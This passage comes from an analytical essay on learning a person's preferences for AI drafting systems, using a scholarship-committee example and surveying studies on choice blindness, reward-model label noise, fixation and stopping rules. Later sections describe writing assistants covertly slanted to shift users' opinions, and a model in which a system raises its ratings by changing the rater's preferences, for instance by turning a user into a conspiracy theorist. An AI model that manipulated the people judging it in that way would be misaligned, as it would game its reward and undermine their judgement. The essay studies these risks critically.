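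These figures look worse than the kidney results partly because they compare two single answers. Someone who departs from her usual answer 10% of the time gives the same answer twice in $0.9^2 + 0.1^2$, or 82%, of cases. Agreement of 68% corresponds to departures about 20% of the time. This conversion is rough because the participants could also rate the replies as about the same. The researchers then tested their models only on strong preferences, which makes the test cleaner but leaves out the close calls, where the chair most needs help.

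### Does practice help?

*Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999) reports that most researchers take a middle position on whether preferences exist before people choose. People construct preferences when a kind of choice is new to them, and these can become stable with effort, repeated choices and experience. The first two groups in the kidney study may have been constructing preferences in this way when they narrowed their rules.

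But repeated choice may teach people a habit instead of a preference. *Choice construction versus preference construction* (Amir and Levav, 2008) raises this problem for preferences that people learn in a particular context. Suppose the system always shows the chair three applicants: one with great need, one with excellent grades, and one in between. She gets used to picking the one in between because that seems fair. Her answers become very consistent, and the system's weights settle.

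For example, she sees Amara (need 8, grades 5), Ben (need 5, grades 9) and Elena (7 on both), and picks Elena. Elena outscores Amara only if

$$7 > 8w + 5(1-w),$$

which means that $w$ is below 2/3. She outscores Ben only if

$$7 > 5w + 9(1-w),$$

which means that $w$ is above 1/2. The system concludes that the weight on need lies between 0.5 and 0.67, although the chair never weighed need against grades. The next year it has to choose between Chloe (need 8, grades 4) and Dan (need 6, grades 8). Every weight in that range puts Dan first, so Dan gets the award because of a habit that has nothing to do with either of them.

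What people learn in one context sometimes does carry over to another. Shen and Liu (2016), in *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences*, used the fact that an option looks better next to a similar but inferior one. Amara, for example, would look better beside an applicant with need 7 and grades 4, whom she beats on both. In the paper's first experiment, people who had chosen an option with this advantage were later less likely to pick the middle option from a new set than people who had chosen the equivalent option from a set of two.

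This result suggests that an earlier choice can make people less open to a different influence later. It doesn't show that the earlier choice was a good guide to what they wanted, since the inferior option may have helped produce it. Studies disagree about how long such effects last. Shen and Liu cite one report of constructed preferences lasting for years and another, by Simon and colleagues, of preferences fading within minutes. Simon and colleagues also question whether lasting effects would be desirable, because a preference formed for one decision would then restrict many later ones.

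Even if the chair gives the same answers each time, that doesn't show whether she had a preference before she saw any drafts. *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008) argues that stable preferences are compatible with theories that people construct their preferences. The students whose prices for a keyboard varied with their social security numbers were also consistent.

### Do stated reasons match choices?

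The chair often gives reasons in her critiques. Even if these reasons are more consistent than her choices, they can still give a system the wrong account of how she chooses.

In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people who handle email at work to each compare 15 pairs of imaginary emails and choose which one in each pair they would rather have AI help with. The pairs were drawn from 16 emails that varied in urgency, the effort needed to reply, the importance of the sender, and whether the request was routine. Effort predicted which emails people chose (correlation 0.60 across the 16 emails), while urgency had a correlation of about zero. Yet when asked what mattered most, people ranked urgency first.

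Lai and colleagues overstate this result by calling it a complete inversion, since effort came a close second in people's own rankings, with an average rank of 2.18 against 2.06 for urgency. The effect of urgency may also have depended on whether the email was routine, though the evidence for this was not statistically significant. If so, an average effect near zero could hide effects in opposite directions.

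They also report that 20.3% of the reasons people gave while choosing mentioned urgency, compared with 66% of their comments afterwards. Most of that increase comes from people mentioning more themes afterwards, 2.8 per comment on average compared with about one before. As a share of all themes, urgency rose only from about 20% to 24%.

Still, people's stated priorities predicted their choices poorly. A formula that weighted the four features by people's rankings predicted 57.7% of choices, slightly fewer than equal weights did (58.9%). Weights fitted to the choices reached 61.3%, but this figure is probably too high because Lai and colleagues tested those weights on the same choices.

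*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined PRISM, a much larger public dataset. In late 2023, 1,396 people rated how much they cared about seven qualities of AI replies, such as being factual or creative, and then held about six conversations each. Up to four models answered the opening message of each conversation, and people rated every answer from 1 to 100, which produced 29,347 usable ratings.

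Length had the strongest link with ratings, though the survey hadn't asked about it. An answer one standard deviation longer than other answers to the same message scored 5.6 points higher. Chen and colleagues also built a text measure for each quality in the survey. People who cared more about a quality gave its measure only 0.09 points more weight on average (95% interval −0.08 to 0.25).

This was partly because the measures were poor, though it could also mean that people don't know what they reward. The measure for factual answers counted numbers and capitalised words, and it was almost unrelated to whether people found an answer factual. Chen and colleagues then replaced the text measures with other participants' opinions of each model. The average effect rose to 0.93 points, and people who cared more about a quality gave higher ratings to models that others thought had it. People's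 priorities were therefore related to their ratings, though they poorly predicted which features of a text people would like.

Concrete complaints were more informative about length. People who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight, and the link remained when Chen and colleagues used only earlier conversations. How a person ranked the qualities against each other added no detectable information about the weight they gave length. People's absolute ratings of how much each quality mattered added some, mainly because those who cared more about AI reflecting their own values gave length less weight. For the chair's system, "this paragraph is too long" may therefore be a better basis for an edit than "I value clarity". However, the evidence covers only length, and the method for spotting requests for shorter answers missed about four-fifths of them.

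The reasons people gave for their choices mostly matched their impressions of the answers. Someone who said they chose an answer for its helpfulness usually rated it as helpful (standardised association 0.55), but the reasons had almost no association with measurements of the same qualities in the text (about 0.01). If the chair says Amara's paragraph is more convincing, we learn the chair's impression of it, but the chair may not know that its length made it convincing.

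People who choose consistently aren't necessarily good at explaining their choices. In the kidney study, the participants with the most stable answers had the largest gap between how important they rated each feature and how much it affected their choices. They relied on few features but reported using more.

### When should the system stop?

A natural rule is to stop when the chair has accepted several drafts in a row. Suppose each draft asks her to approve one ranking of two applicants, and she departs from her usual answer 10% of the time. Even if the specification always gives her usual answer, it will match a fresh answer only 90% of the time. If her departures are independent, the chance that she accepts 20 drafts in a row is

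$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12.$$

So a perfect specification would fail this test about seven times in eight. The next table shows how quickly the problem grows. The 1% and 14% rows roughly match the easy and divisive pairs in Boerstler and colleagues' second experiment.

| How often she departs from her usual answer | Chance of 20 acceptances in a row | Average number of drafts before the first such run ends |
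|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 22 |
| 6% | 29% | 41 |
| 10% | 12% | 72 |
| 14% | 5% | 139 |
| 20% | 1% | 429 |

The result depends heavily on which cases the drafts contain. Twenty acceptances may show little more than that the applicants were easy to rank.

A clean run is also weak evidence that the specification is right. Suppose the specification contradicts the chair's usual answer in one case in 20, and she still departs from that answer 10% of the time. She then accepts a draft with probability $0.95 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.1$, or 0.86, and accepts 20 in a row about 5% of the time. With a perfect specification, she would accept 20 in a row 12% of the time, which is only about two and a half times as often.

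Each mistaken objection can make a good specification worse. If the weight of 0.7 is right but the chair one day mistakenly ranks Ben above Amara, a system that treats that ranking as certain has to lower the weight below 4/7.

A better approach would be to repeat some cases to estimate how often she disagrees with herself, and stop when she objects to drafts no more often than that. Over 100 drafts, a perfect specification would draw about 10 objections, and one that was wrong in 20% of cases would draw about 26. A rule that allowed up to 15 objections would accept the perfect specification about 96% of the time and the flawed one less than 1% of the time. But a specification that was wrong in 5% of cases would draw about 14 objections and pass roughly two-thirds of the time. Detecting an error rate that low would take far more drafts than a scholarship committee is likely to read.

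### Telling noise from a change of mind

Repeated cases can also show whether the chair has changed her mind. Suppose she judges Amara and Ben ten times and picks Ben twice. Her stability is 80% regardless of when she picks Ben. Those two answers are probably slips if they are scattered, but she may have changed her mind if they are the last two, because two randomly placed slips would both come at the end only 1 time in 45.

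With more cases, the system can compare repeats within a session with repeats across sessions. If the chair departs from her usual answer 10% of the time, two answers to the same case will differ 18% of the time. If nothing has changed, that figure should be the same whether the answers are minutes or weeks apart. Suppose they differ 18% of the time within a session but 34% of the time between the spring session and the autumn one. If her usual answer has reversed in a share $c$ of the cases, answers to those will differ 82% of the time, so

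$$0.18(1-c) + 0.82c = 0.34,$$

which gives $c = 0.25$. She has changed her mind about a quarter of the cases, and the rest of the disagreement is noise. Keswani and colleagues showed each repeated pair twice per session, so their data would allow this comparison, but their stability score combines all of a person's answers.

Without repeated cases, noise is easy to mistake for unstable tastes. Chen and colleagues randomly split each person's conversations into two halves and used each half to estimate how much weight the person gave to features such as length. The two estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. The correlations were almost as low when the researchers simulated people with stable differences in taste, because six conversations are too few to measure one person's weights.

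*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes varying how the system asks as well as when. It treats random changes in a person's answers over time as a sign that they have no real view, changes with the wording as a sign of a constructed preference, and changes with the order of the options as a sign that they may not be paying attention. These checks would give the chair's system more information than repetition alone, but random changes could be misleading, because someone who firmly believes that two applicants are equally deserving would also choose between them at random.

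None of these checks can show whether the system should follow a real change. When participants in the kidney study came to rely on fewer features, they may have been working out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired and looking for a shortcut. Keswani and colleagues argue that a system should follow the first kind of change and ignore the second, and that people usually can't tell them apart from a record of choices. The same is true if the chair stops considering grades after reading forty files. The system could ask her again the next morning. If she considers grades again, she was probably tired. If she doesn't, the change is more than a passing mood, but it could still rest on a mistake about what grades predict.

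Keswani and colleagues suggest asking people why they changed their answers. This should help when the chair can point to a specific reason, such as a new fact about student aid. It will help less if she has only a general impression, since people's accounts of what drives their choices can be wrong. The system could also show her the old and new answers together, as Benjamin and colleagues did with their students, and let her decide which she stands by.

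## Do the drafts change what people want?

If the scholarship chair changes her mind between spring and autumn, the drafts may be the reason. Months of reading the system's lists may have shaped her idea of a good one. In that case, her approval of the final list is weak evidence that the system found what she wanted at the start.

A rough calculation shows how much less her approval tells us if the drafts have changed what she wants. Suppose there is an even chance that the specification matches what she wanted before she saw any drafts. If it matches, she approves the final draft 90% of the time. If it doesn't match and the drafts haven't affected her, she approves 20% of the time, so her approval raises the chance of a match from 50% to 82%. If the drafts have instead drawn her towards whatever the system proposed, she might approve a specification that doesn't match 70% of the time, and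 her approval would raise the chance only to 56%. She could be equally pleased in both cases, so asking how satisfied she is won't distinguish them.

### Choice blindness

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues demonstrated choice blindness by asking people to choose between two faces, secretly swapping the chosen face for the other one, and asking them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and often gave detailed, confident reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

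In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu tried the same trick on people who were judging AI replies. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of replies. After some of the choices, Wu showed participants a single reply on a new page, under a heading that said they had selected it, and asked them to explain why. In four of the 20 comparisons, it was the reply they had rejected.

Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs. One participant chose an answer that used the planet Venus to explain why people call Lucifer the morning star. The next page showed the rejected answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

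People didn't object to 91% of the swaps, but this doesn't show that all of those swaps changed what they preferred. In 42 cases (21% of all swaps), the person's explanation drew on details of the swapped reply. In 69, it drew on the reply they had originally chosen, and in 71 it was too vague to tell. Some people may also have noticed a swap and kept quiet. Nine people who hadn't objected to any swap described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards.

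The sample was small, and the swaps were also easy to miss because the texts were unfamiliar and participants couldn't see the two replies side by side when they gave their reasons. The chair knows Amara and Ben, and would probably notice if the system showed her ranking of them reversed.

The risk to her is greater when the system paraphrases her comments. It might write, "You want need to come first, with grades as a tiebreaker," and ask her to confirm. Her original comment may be several screens back, and she may agree because the sentence sounds like something she would say. This confirmation is a standard step in the drafting cycle, and it would be a better check if the system showed her original words next to the paraphrase.

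Other experiments suggest that choice blindness can change later preferences. Wu cites one in which people whose chosen face was swapped for another came to favor the new face in later choices, and another in which secretly reversing people's answers about politics shifted how they intended to vote. So if the chair confirms a rule she never proposed, she may start to apply it.

### What wrong labels do to a reward model

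Wu also tested what would happen to RLHF if many recorded preferences were wrong. He took 160,800 pairs of replies, swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in some of them at random, and trained reward models on the result. He then measured the average gap between the models' scores for the better and worse replies in pairs he had left alone. This gap halved when he swapped about 16% of the labels for a small model and 33% for a larger one.

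The usual measure of quality, how often the model scores the better reply higher, changed little. For the small model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were swapped and by 4.5 points when 30% were.

The Bradley–Terry formula explains part of the difference. Suppose people choose reply A over reply B 80% of the time. The formula gives a gap in scores of $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or 1.39. If 20% of the labels are then swapped, A wins in

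$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$$

of the records, and the gap falls to $\ln(0.68/0.32)$, or 0.75. The gap has almost halved, but A still comes out ahead, and accuracy depends only on which reply is ahead.

Accuracy can also understate how much a model's rankings change. With 30% of labels swapped, the small model ranked about 20% of the test pairs differently from the model with no swaps. Some of those changes were corrections and others were new errors, so their effects on accuracy partly cancelled out. Swapping the labels on the closest calls, the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps, reversed the model's ranking in 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when the swaps fell on the clearest pairs.

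The two experiments don't measure how many labels are wrong in practice. A real annotation platform would have recorded what Wu's participants first chose, and their failure to notice a swap afterwards wouldn't have changed that record. Together, the experiments suggest only that if drafts did distort people's judgements of close cases, the distortion would be hard to detect, both for the people themselves and from the usual accuracy figure.

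### First drafts narrow the search

A draft can also influence people by holding their attention on one idea, which design researchers call fixation. *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a team discussing green transport for a city. Somebody suggests electric buses, and the team talks about electric vehicles for an hour, until a latecomer asks about bicycles.

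In one experiment, 60 people with some experience of visual design had 20 minutes to sketch as many characters for a chatbot as they could. Everyone first saw the same example, which had 14 distinctive features. A third then worked without help, a third could use Google's image search, and a third could use Midjourney, which generates images from descriptions. Two raters counted how many of the example's features reappeared in each sketch.

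Using a statistical model, Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues estimated that a typical sketch repeated about 3.3 of 14 features (24%) when people worked without help, 4.6 (33%) when they used image search and 4.9 (35%) when they used Midjourney. The evidence that both tools increased copying is strong, but the difference between the tools is too small to mean much. The extra copying may have come from looking at pictures, whether or not a machine had made them.

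The other results are weaker. Under the model, the probability that Midjourney reduced the number of sketches is 76%, and the probability that it reduced their variety is 86%. Originality fell by about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The study also used the version of Midjourney available in May 2023, and interfaces have changed a lot since then.

In interviews and records of the sessions, the researchers also saw some people stop copying the example and fixate on Midjourney's images instead, which is closer to what happens with drafts. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes a similar change in people who write with an AI assistant that offers opinionated suggestions. They evaluate and elaborate on the assistant's ideas instead of searching their memories for ideas.

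Fixation doesn't have to change anyone's preferences. The transport team may have liked bicycles best all along but never thought of them. A system that learns from the team's choices would still record a preference among electric vehicles, and those choices wouldn't show that the team had never considered bicycles. Similarly, if every draft divides the money into five small awards, the chair could correct the names for years without considering a full scholarship.

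### Showing several drafts

The obvious remedy is to show the chair several different drafts before she corrects any of them. *Exploration vs. Fixation* (Wen, Phung and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for making images that works roughly this way. Someone who wants a poster about spending less time on phones first sees a grid of short ideas from distant subjects such as mythology, history and internet jokes. They can add or edit ideas, and the tool generates an image only when they choose an idea.

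The tool also offers alternatives when people revise an image. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to make a street scene "more lively", and it changes the time of day. The result is roughly right, so the person accepts it and never considers adding groups of people. The tool instead turns such a request into a few settings, each with several options.

In one study, 24 people made posters with both this tool and ChatGPT, and their images were more novel and more varied when they used the tool. This supports the remedy, but the systems differed in several ways, so we can't credit the improvement to the grid alone. More varied posters also aren't necessarily closer to what people wanted. And the ideas in the grid still came from a language model, so the model had a large influence on what people considered.

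The chair's case shows both the benefit and the limit. Suppose she would accept any weight on need between 0.4 and 0.8. If the system shows her one list, weighted at 0.5, she accepts it, and the system's arbitrary starting point becomes her specification. If it shows her lists weighted at 0.45, 0.6 and 0.75, she has to compare them and may find a reason to prefer one. But she may also pick the middle list out of habit, as she did with Elena. The system could test for this by later showing her lists weighted at 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9. If she switches from 0.6 to 0.75, she is probably choosing the list because it is in the middle.

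Several drafts also take longer to read, so it makes sense to offer them early, when a wrong direction would cost the most.

### Writing assistants that shift opinions

The clearest evidence that suggestions change people's views comes from experiments with biased writing assistants. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had a GPT-3-based assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had secretly instructed it to argue for one side.

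People who wrote posts with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue for the side it favored as people who wrote alone. Convenience explains only part of this. People took only 11.5% of their sentences whole from the assistant, and those who spent four to six minutes on the task also favored its side, though less than those who finished quickly.

The shift also appeared in a survey after the writing task. Of the people who had written alone, 35% said social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those whose assistant was slanted toward that view. The average shift in each direction was about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is small for one person but could matter if millions of people use the same assistant. Few people noticed the slant, and even among those who disagreed with it, only 30% said the suggestions were unbalanced.

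Jakesch and colleagues asked about people's original opinions only after the task, when the assistant might already have affected their answers. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), a larger replication that dealt with this problem, reports two experiments with 2,582 people. Dolan (2026) describes the experiments in a news report, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

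In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. Those who wrote with an assistant whose suggestions favoured the tests ended up almost half a point more in favour of them, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. A third group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing and shifted less, so the arguments don't explain the whole effect. Attitudes also shifted among the roughly 30% of people who used none of the suggested words.

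In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of people who used a biased assistant shifted towards its position, while the control group's didn't change. Neither warning some participants about the bias beforehand nor telling others about it immediately afterwards reduced the shift.

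We don't know how long these changes last, because both experiments measured attitudes soon after the writing. The assistants were also deliberately one-sided. Most drafting systems presumably aren't, but they could easily have a slant that nobody intended. If the system that writes paragraphs about applicants tends to praise perseverance, the chair may come to value it more, even if she rewrites every paragraph. A note that reads "this draft reflects the system's assumptions" might do little to prevent this.

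People also defer to AI systems on simpler questions. Glickman and Sharot (2025), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, asked people whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then showed them a biased system's answer. People changed their answer in about 33% of trials where the system's answer differed from theirs, and in 0.3% where it matched. That question has a correct answer, so deferring to a system that might be more accurate could be sensible. The chair has less reason to defer about how much need should matter to her.

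The second writing experiment suggests a way to check for this kind of influence. The system could ask the chair to judge 20 pairs of applicants before she sees any drafts, then repeat some of those pairs after a few weeks of drafting. Suppose her first choices imply a weight of 0.7, the system's drafts start from 0.5, and her later choices imply 0.55. She may have learned something from the applications, or the drafts may have shifted her choices toward their starting weight. If a second committee member also starts at 0.7, sees drafts that start from 0.9, and moves to 0.85, the drafts are the more likely cause. Two people are too few to establish this, but a college with many committees could run a proper experiment.

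### When a system can change its own judge

If the drafts changed what the chair wants, a designer has to decide which of the chair's preferences the system should serve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem with a model in which a system's actions can change the preferences of the person who rates them.

Their simplest example is Bob, whom the system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob would at first rate being shown conspiracy theories at −100, but would rate it at +100 once he believed them. After three rounds, his ratings would add up to +100, compared with zero if the system left him alone. A system that maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives in each round would therefore convert him.

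The same thing could happen more gently to the chair. Suppose that each year the system can offer a plain list ranked by need, or a list of star students with admiring profiles. She begins by caring mainly about need. After a year of profiles she cares mainly about achievement, and after a year of plain lists she cares mainly about need. She rates each list out of 10:

| What she cares about at the time | Plain list | Star list |
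|---|---|---|
| Need | 6 | 2 |
| Achievement | 4 | 9 |

Over three years of plain lists, her preferences never change, and the total is 18 by any of her standards. Over three years of star lists, she gives ratings of 2, 9 and 9. The total is 20 by the preferences she has each year, 6 by those she started with, and 27 by those she has at the end.

| Whose preferences count | Three plain lists | Three star lists | The system offers |
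|---|---|---|---|
| Hers at the start | 18 | 6 | Plain lists |
| Hers in each year | 18 | 20 | Star lists |
| Hers at the end | 18 | 27 | Star lists |

Scoring by her preferences in each year favors changing them if the process is long enough. Plain lists score higher over two years, by 12 to 11, but star lists score higher over three years or more. Scoring by her preferences at the end is worse in this respect, because changing them gives a higher score even over a single year, by 9 to 6.

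A drafting system that counts only whether the chair approves the final draft relies on the preferences she has at the end of the process. Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF for chatbots is similar, because people judge replies after reading them, when flattery or missing information may already have affected their judgement. But the problem takes this form only if training rewards the system for influencing people. The coactive algorithm has no plan to change what the chair wants, although its drafts may still do so by accident.

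Following the chair's initial preferences can also be a mistake. Suppose she begins with the prejudice against applicants from one part of town. The "star list" now includes strong applicants from there, with accurate profiles by teachers who know them, and she is glad to fund them after reading the profiles. The ratings could be the same as before. A system that followed her initial preferences would keep those applicants off the list for good, and most people would think that a worse result. Carroll and colleagues retell their own examples and also conclude that we may not be able to tell from the numbers alone whether a change is desirable.

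Following someone's first preferences can also make them miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate the life. An assistant that served only his original ambition would keep him writing poetry anyway.

They consider other standards as well, and each has a cost:

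- The system could use the preferences she would have developed without it. Somebody would have to estimate what those are, and the system could no longer help her to improve on them.
- The system could be forbidden to influence her preferences at all. In most of their examples, this leaves it with nothing to do.
- The system could aim only for a good rating on the next draft. This removes long plans to change her, but it can favour clickbait, which people enjoy at the time and which makes them trust the system less later.
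- The designers could decide which preference is the right one. They then have to justify imposing it on her.

Carroll and colleagues also propose allowing influence only when it leaves the person at least as well off as doing nothing would, judged by every preference she might come to have. This would rule out converting Bob. If the committee already uses plain lists, it would also rule out both kinds of star list, because the chair who cares about need rates every star list lower. The rule would therefore exclude the profiles that would have cured her prejudice, because of that same prejudice.

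These examples are deliberately simple, and they assume the designer knows exactly how each action would change the person. Real designers know much less. But learning more about the chair wouldn't remove the choice, because the table already lists all of her preferences.

### Which changes are legitimate?

Some writers think good help should change what people want. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, point out that societies already try to do this. Schools teach children to value fairness and tolerance, and public health campaigns try to make smoking less attractive. Carroll and colleagues say that influence may be the main reason to use a tutoring system or a therapy chatbot. Similarly, a literature teacher has achieved little if pupils enjoy exactly the same books at the end of the year as at the start.

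Leaving preferences alone may not be neutral. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholars who hold that unequal power shapes what people want from work and how willing they are to speak up for themselves. If a student asks for help with a modest application because she has learned not to expect much, a system that gives her exactly that may help keep her expectations low.

Kanwal and Tran therefore want designers to govern how preferences change instead of treating preferences as fixed targets. They say that a change should be coherent and have a sound basis in knowledge, and that the person should endorse it on reflection. They also say that the system shouldn't manipulate people and that its influence should leave them better able to act for themselves. The chair's change of mind about the part of town could meet all these conditions. Her new enthusiasm for star students might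 lack a sound basis in knowledge if nobody wrote equally vivid profiles of the applicants with the greatest need.

Endorsement is the easiest condition for drafting systems to check, but people can easily endorse a new view for the wrong reason. Most people in the writing experiments thought that their assistants were balanced and had not influenced them. If the system asks the chair whether she endorses her new view, she uses that view to answer. A better test would first show her how her choices had changed since the spring and give her profiles of the neediest applicants, written with as much care as those of the star applicants. If she then went back to putting need first, her enthusiasm for achievement probably depended on the one-sided profiles. If she still favored achievement, she could much more justifiably call that view her own.

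A more cautious view is that someone should be accountable even for good influence. Parents can read a school's syllabus and complain about it, but Jakesch and colleagues point out that the opinions built into a language model may be invisible to its users and even to its developers. Carroll and colleagues add that companies' economic incentives often conflict with their users' wellbeing. Someone could accept that a good teacher should change her pupils' tastes and still not want a commercial drafting tool to do it unasked.

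One way to respect both views is to let the chair decide in advance what kinds of influence she wants. She might ask the system to challenge her with arguments and new facts, but not to write profiles of only some applicants. Carroll and colleagues' model can't represent such wishes directly, and they suggest adding them.

She may later want to cancel her instructions, though. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order her some. If the assistant always follows her earlier instruction, she can't change her mind, and if it always follows her later request, the instruction was pointless. A delay might be enough for a scholarship committee. The chair could cancel a rule about influence at any time, but the change would take effect only the next year, after she had read her original reasons for the rule.

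## Does the specification hold for new cases?

The system is meant to learn the scholarship chair's values so that it can make decisions she won't read, where nobody will catch a mistake. As with Chloe and Dan, her approval of earlier drafts doesn't guarantee that the system will decide new cases as she would.

In the worked example of coactive learning, the system picked the chair's favourite, applicant A, using weights of 0.6 on need and 0.5 on grades, although the chair's own weights were 2 and 1. Suppose the committee lets the system make next year's award without review, and two new people apply.

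| Applicant | Need | Grades | Score by the specification | Chair's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.9 |
| E | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 1.8 |

The system gives the scholarship to E, whereas the chair would have chosen D. The loss is small by her standards, but D doesn't get a scholarship.

### Choosing drafts that expose errors

Only the ratio between the two weights affects the ranking. D has 0.2 more need than E and 0.3 lower grades, so D ranks higher if need counts more than 1.5 times as much as grades. The chair's ratio is 2 and the system's is 1.2. Any pair in which one applicant has more need and the other has better grades has a break-even ratio, like the 1.5 here, and the pair exposes the system's error only if its break-even ratio lies between 1.2 and 2.

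| Pair | Break-even ratio | System picks | Chair picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | 0.83 | C | C |
| A and B | 0.92 | A | A |
| A and C | 1.00 | A | A |
| D and E | 1.50 | E | D |

Even if the chair had ranked all three original applicants, the error would not have shown, and more drafts might not have revealed it either. If need and grades are unrelated and spread evenly between 0 and 1, only about 7% of random pairs have a break-even ratio between 1.2 and 2. The chair would therefore accept the system's choice in 20 random pairs in a row about 21% of the time.

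The system can do much better by choosing the pairs. It can keep several specifications that fit every correction so far, such as ratios of 1.2 and 2, and look for a case on which they disagree. If each pair halves the remaining range of ratios, ten pairs narrow it about a thousandfold, as long as the chair makes no mistakes.

The chair is more likely to make mistakes on close calls, and D and E are only 0.1 apart by her own utility. The system could instead invent applicant F, with need of 1 and grades of 0.1, and applicant G, with need of 0.4 and grades of 1. Their break-even ratio is also 1.5, but the chair values F at 2.1 and G at 1.8. This gap is three times as wide, so the pair tests the same ratio with less risk of a mistake.

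A comparison shows which option someone prefers, but not why. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, therefore ask people which features mattered as well as which option they prefer. If someone picks one of two mushrooms for its colour and shape, the system infers that weight didn't matter. It then adds an imaginary comparison in which the mushrooms swap weights and the choice stays the same. In tests on picking mushrooms and booking flights, the system learned to score options accurately from fewer comparisons than it needed with choices alone, and people didn't find the extra questions significantly more work.

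The inference is risky when people leave out something they care about. Suppose the chair prefers A to C and mentions only need. The system adds a comparison in which A and C swap grades, and the two comparisons together suggest that grades don't count. The system would then rank an applicant with need of 0.6 and grades of 0.1 above one with need of 0.55 and grades of 0.9, although the chair values the first at 1.3 and the second at 2.0.

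### How many cases a test needs

To find out how often the specification is wrong, the chair can judge a random sample of held-out cases and compare her answers with the system's. If the specification is wrong in a share $p$ of all cases, the chance of seeing no disagreement in $n$ of them is $(1-p)^n$. The largest error rate that a clean test leaves open at 95% confidence is the one for which

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

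| Held-out cases with no disagreement | Error rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

As a rule of thumb, the limit is 3 divided by the number of cases. A test of thirty cases would take the chair an afternoon, but the weights of 0.6 and 0.5 would pass it about one time in ten. Three hundred cases without an error are much stronger evidence, but a system that passed them could still get about 100 of its next 10,000 decisions wrong. The calculation also assumes that the chair always gives her usual answer.

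The limit applies only to cases like those in the sample. Suppose the college opens a programme for adults returning to education, and many of them have great need and poor grades. If a third of the choices now resemble the one between D and E, the system will get that third wrong, however well it did on last year's applicants.

The pairs that are best for teaching the system can't be used to measure its error rate. The system selected them because rival specifications disagree about them, so they would overstate how often it errs. If the chair edits the specification after seeing where it failed, she has used the test cases as drafts and needs new cases for the next test.

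### Asking questions instead of waiting for instructions

The participant who changed their mind about ".edu" addresses was in Li and Tamkin's study, one of the most careful comparisons of ways to get a specification from people. Its 388 participants had up to five minutes each. Some wrote a paragraph for GPT-4, while others answered open questions from the model, answered yes-or-no questions, or judged examples that the model invented. Judging examples is the closest of these methods to correcting drafts. In the task about news articles, two more groups judged real articles, chosen either at random or to cover a range of subjects.

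On the held-out cases, open questions did at least as well as written paragraphs.

| Task | People | Held-out cases | Open questions compared with a written paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which news articles the person would read | 183 | 16 | Better |
| When it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread | 121 | 28 | About the same |
| What counts as a well-formed email address | 84 | 54 | Better |

The score was the probability the model gave to the person's real answer. If the model put the chance of "yes" at 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no. Li and colleagues measured improvement minute by minute, which favors methods that learn quickly. After five minutes, the methods that used questions or invented examples were still generally ahead, but often not by a statistically significant margin, so their main advantage may be speed.

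For news articles, open questions also beat both ways of judging real articles. One answer about a person's hobbies can cover hundreds of articles instead of the one covered by a thumbs up. The result for email addresses is less impressive than it looks, because the written paragraphs didn't help in that task. Only the invented examples did significantly better than no information. This makes sense if people don't know their own rules for email addresses until they see a strange one.

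People who wrote paragraphs thought they had covered more than they had. On average, they rated how fully they had described their preferences for articles at 5.3 out of 7 before seeing the held-out cases and 3.9 afterwards. In the task about stealing bread, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8. People also said the model's questions and examples raised more new points in the bread and email tasks than in the news task, probably because those tasks have more odd cases.

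A model's questions can also be bad. When Li and colleagues tried Mixtral, an open model, one participant mentioned liking post-apocalyptic fiction, and Mixtral's questions were still about it more than ten turns later. When the participant asked to talk about running instead, the reply was a question about whether they had read about how running builds resilience in emergencies. Mixtral's overall results were close to GPT-4's, but that participant spent most of the five minutes on one interest.

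A more recent model didn't always interpret the answers better. When Li and colleagues gave the same conversations to GPT-4o, open questions kept their lead for news articles but fell behind for email addresses. One person answered "no" when asked whether an address should contain a full stop after the @ sign. GPT-4o predicted that they would reject "user@domain.edu", but they accepted it. Li and colleagues call the first answer noisy, but the person may only have meant that the full stop is optional.

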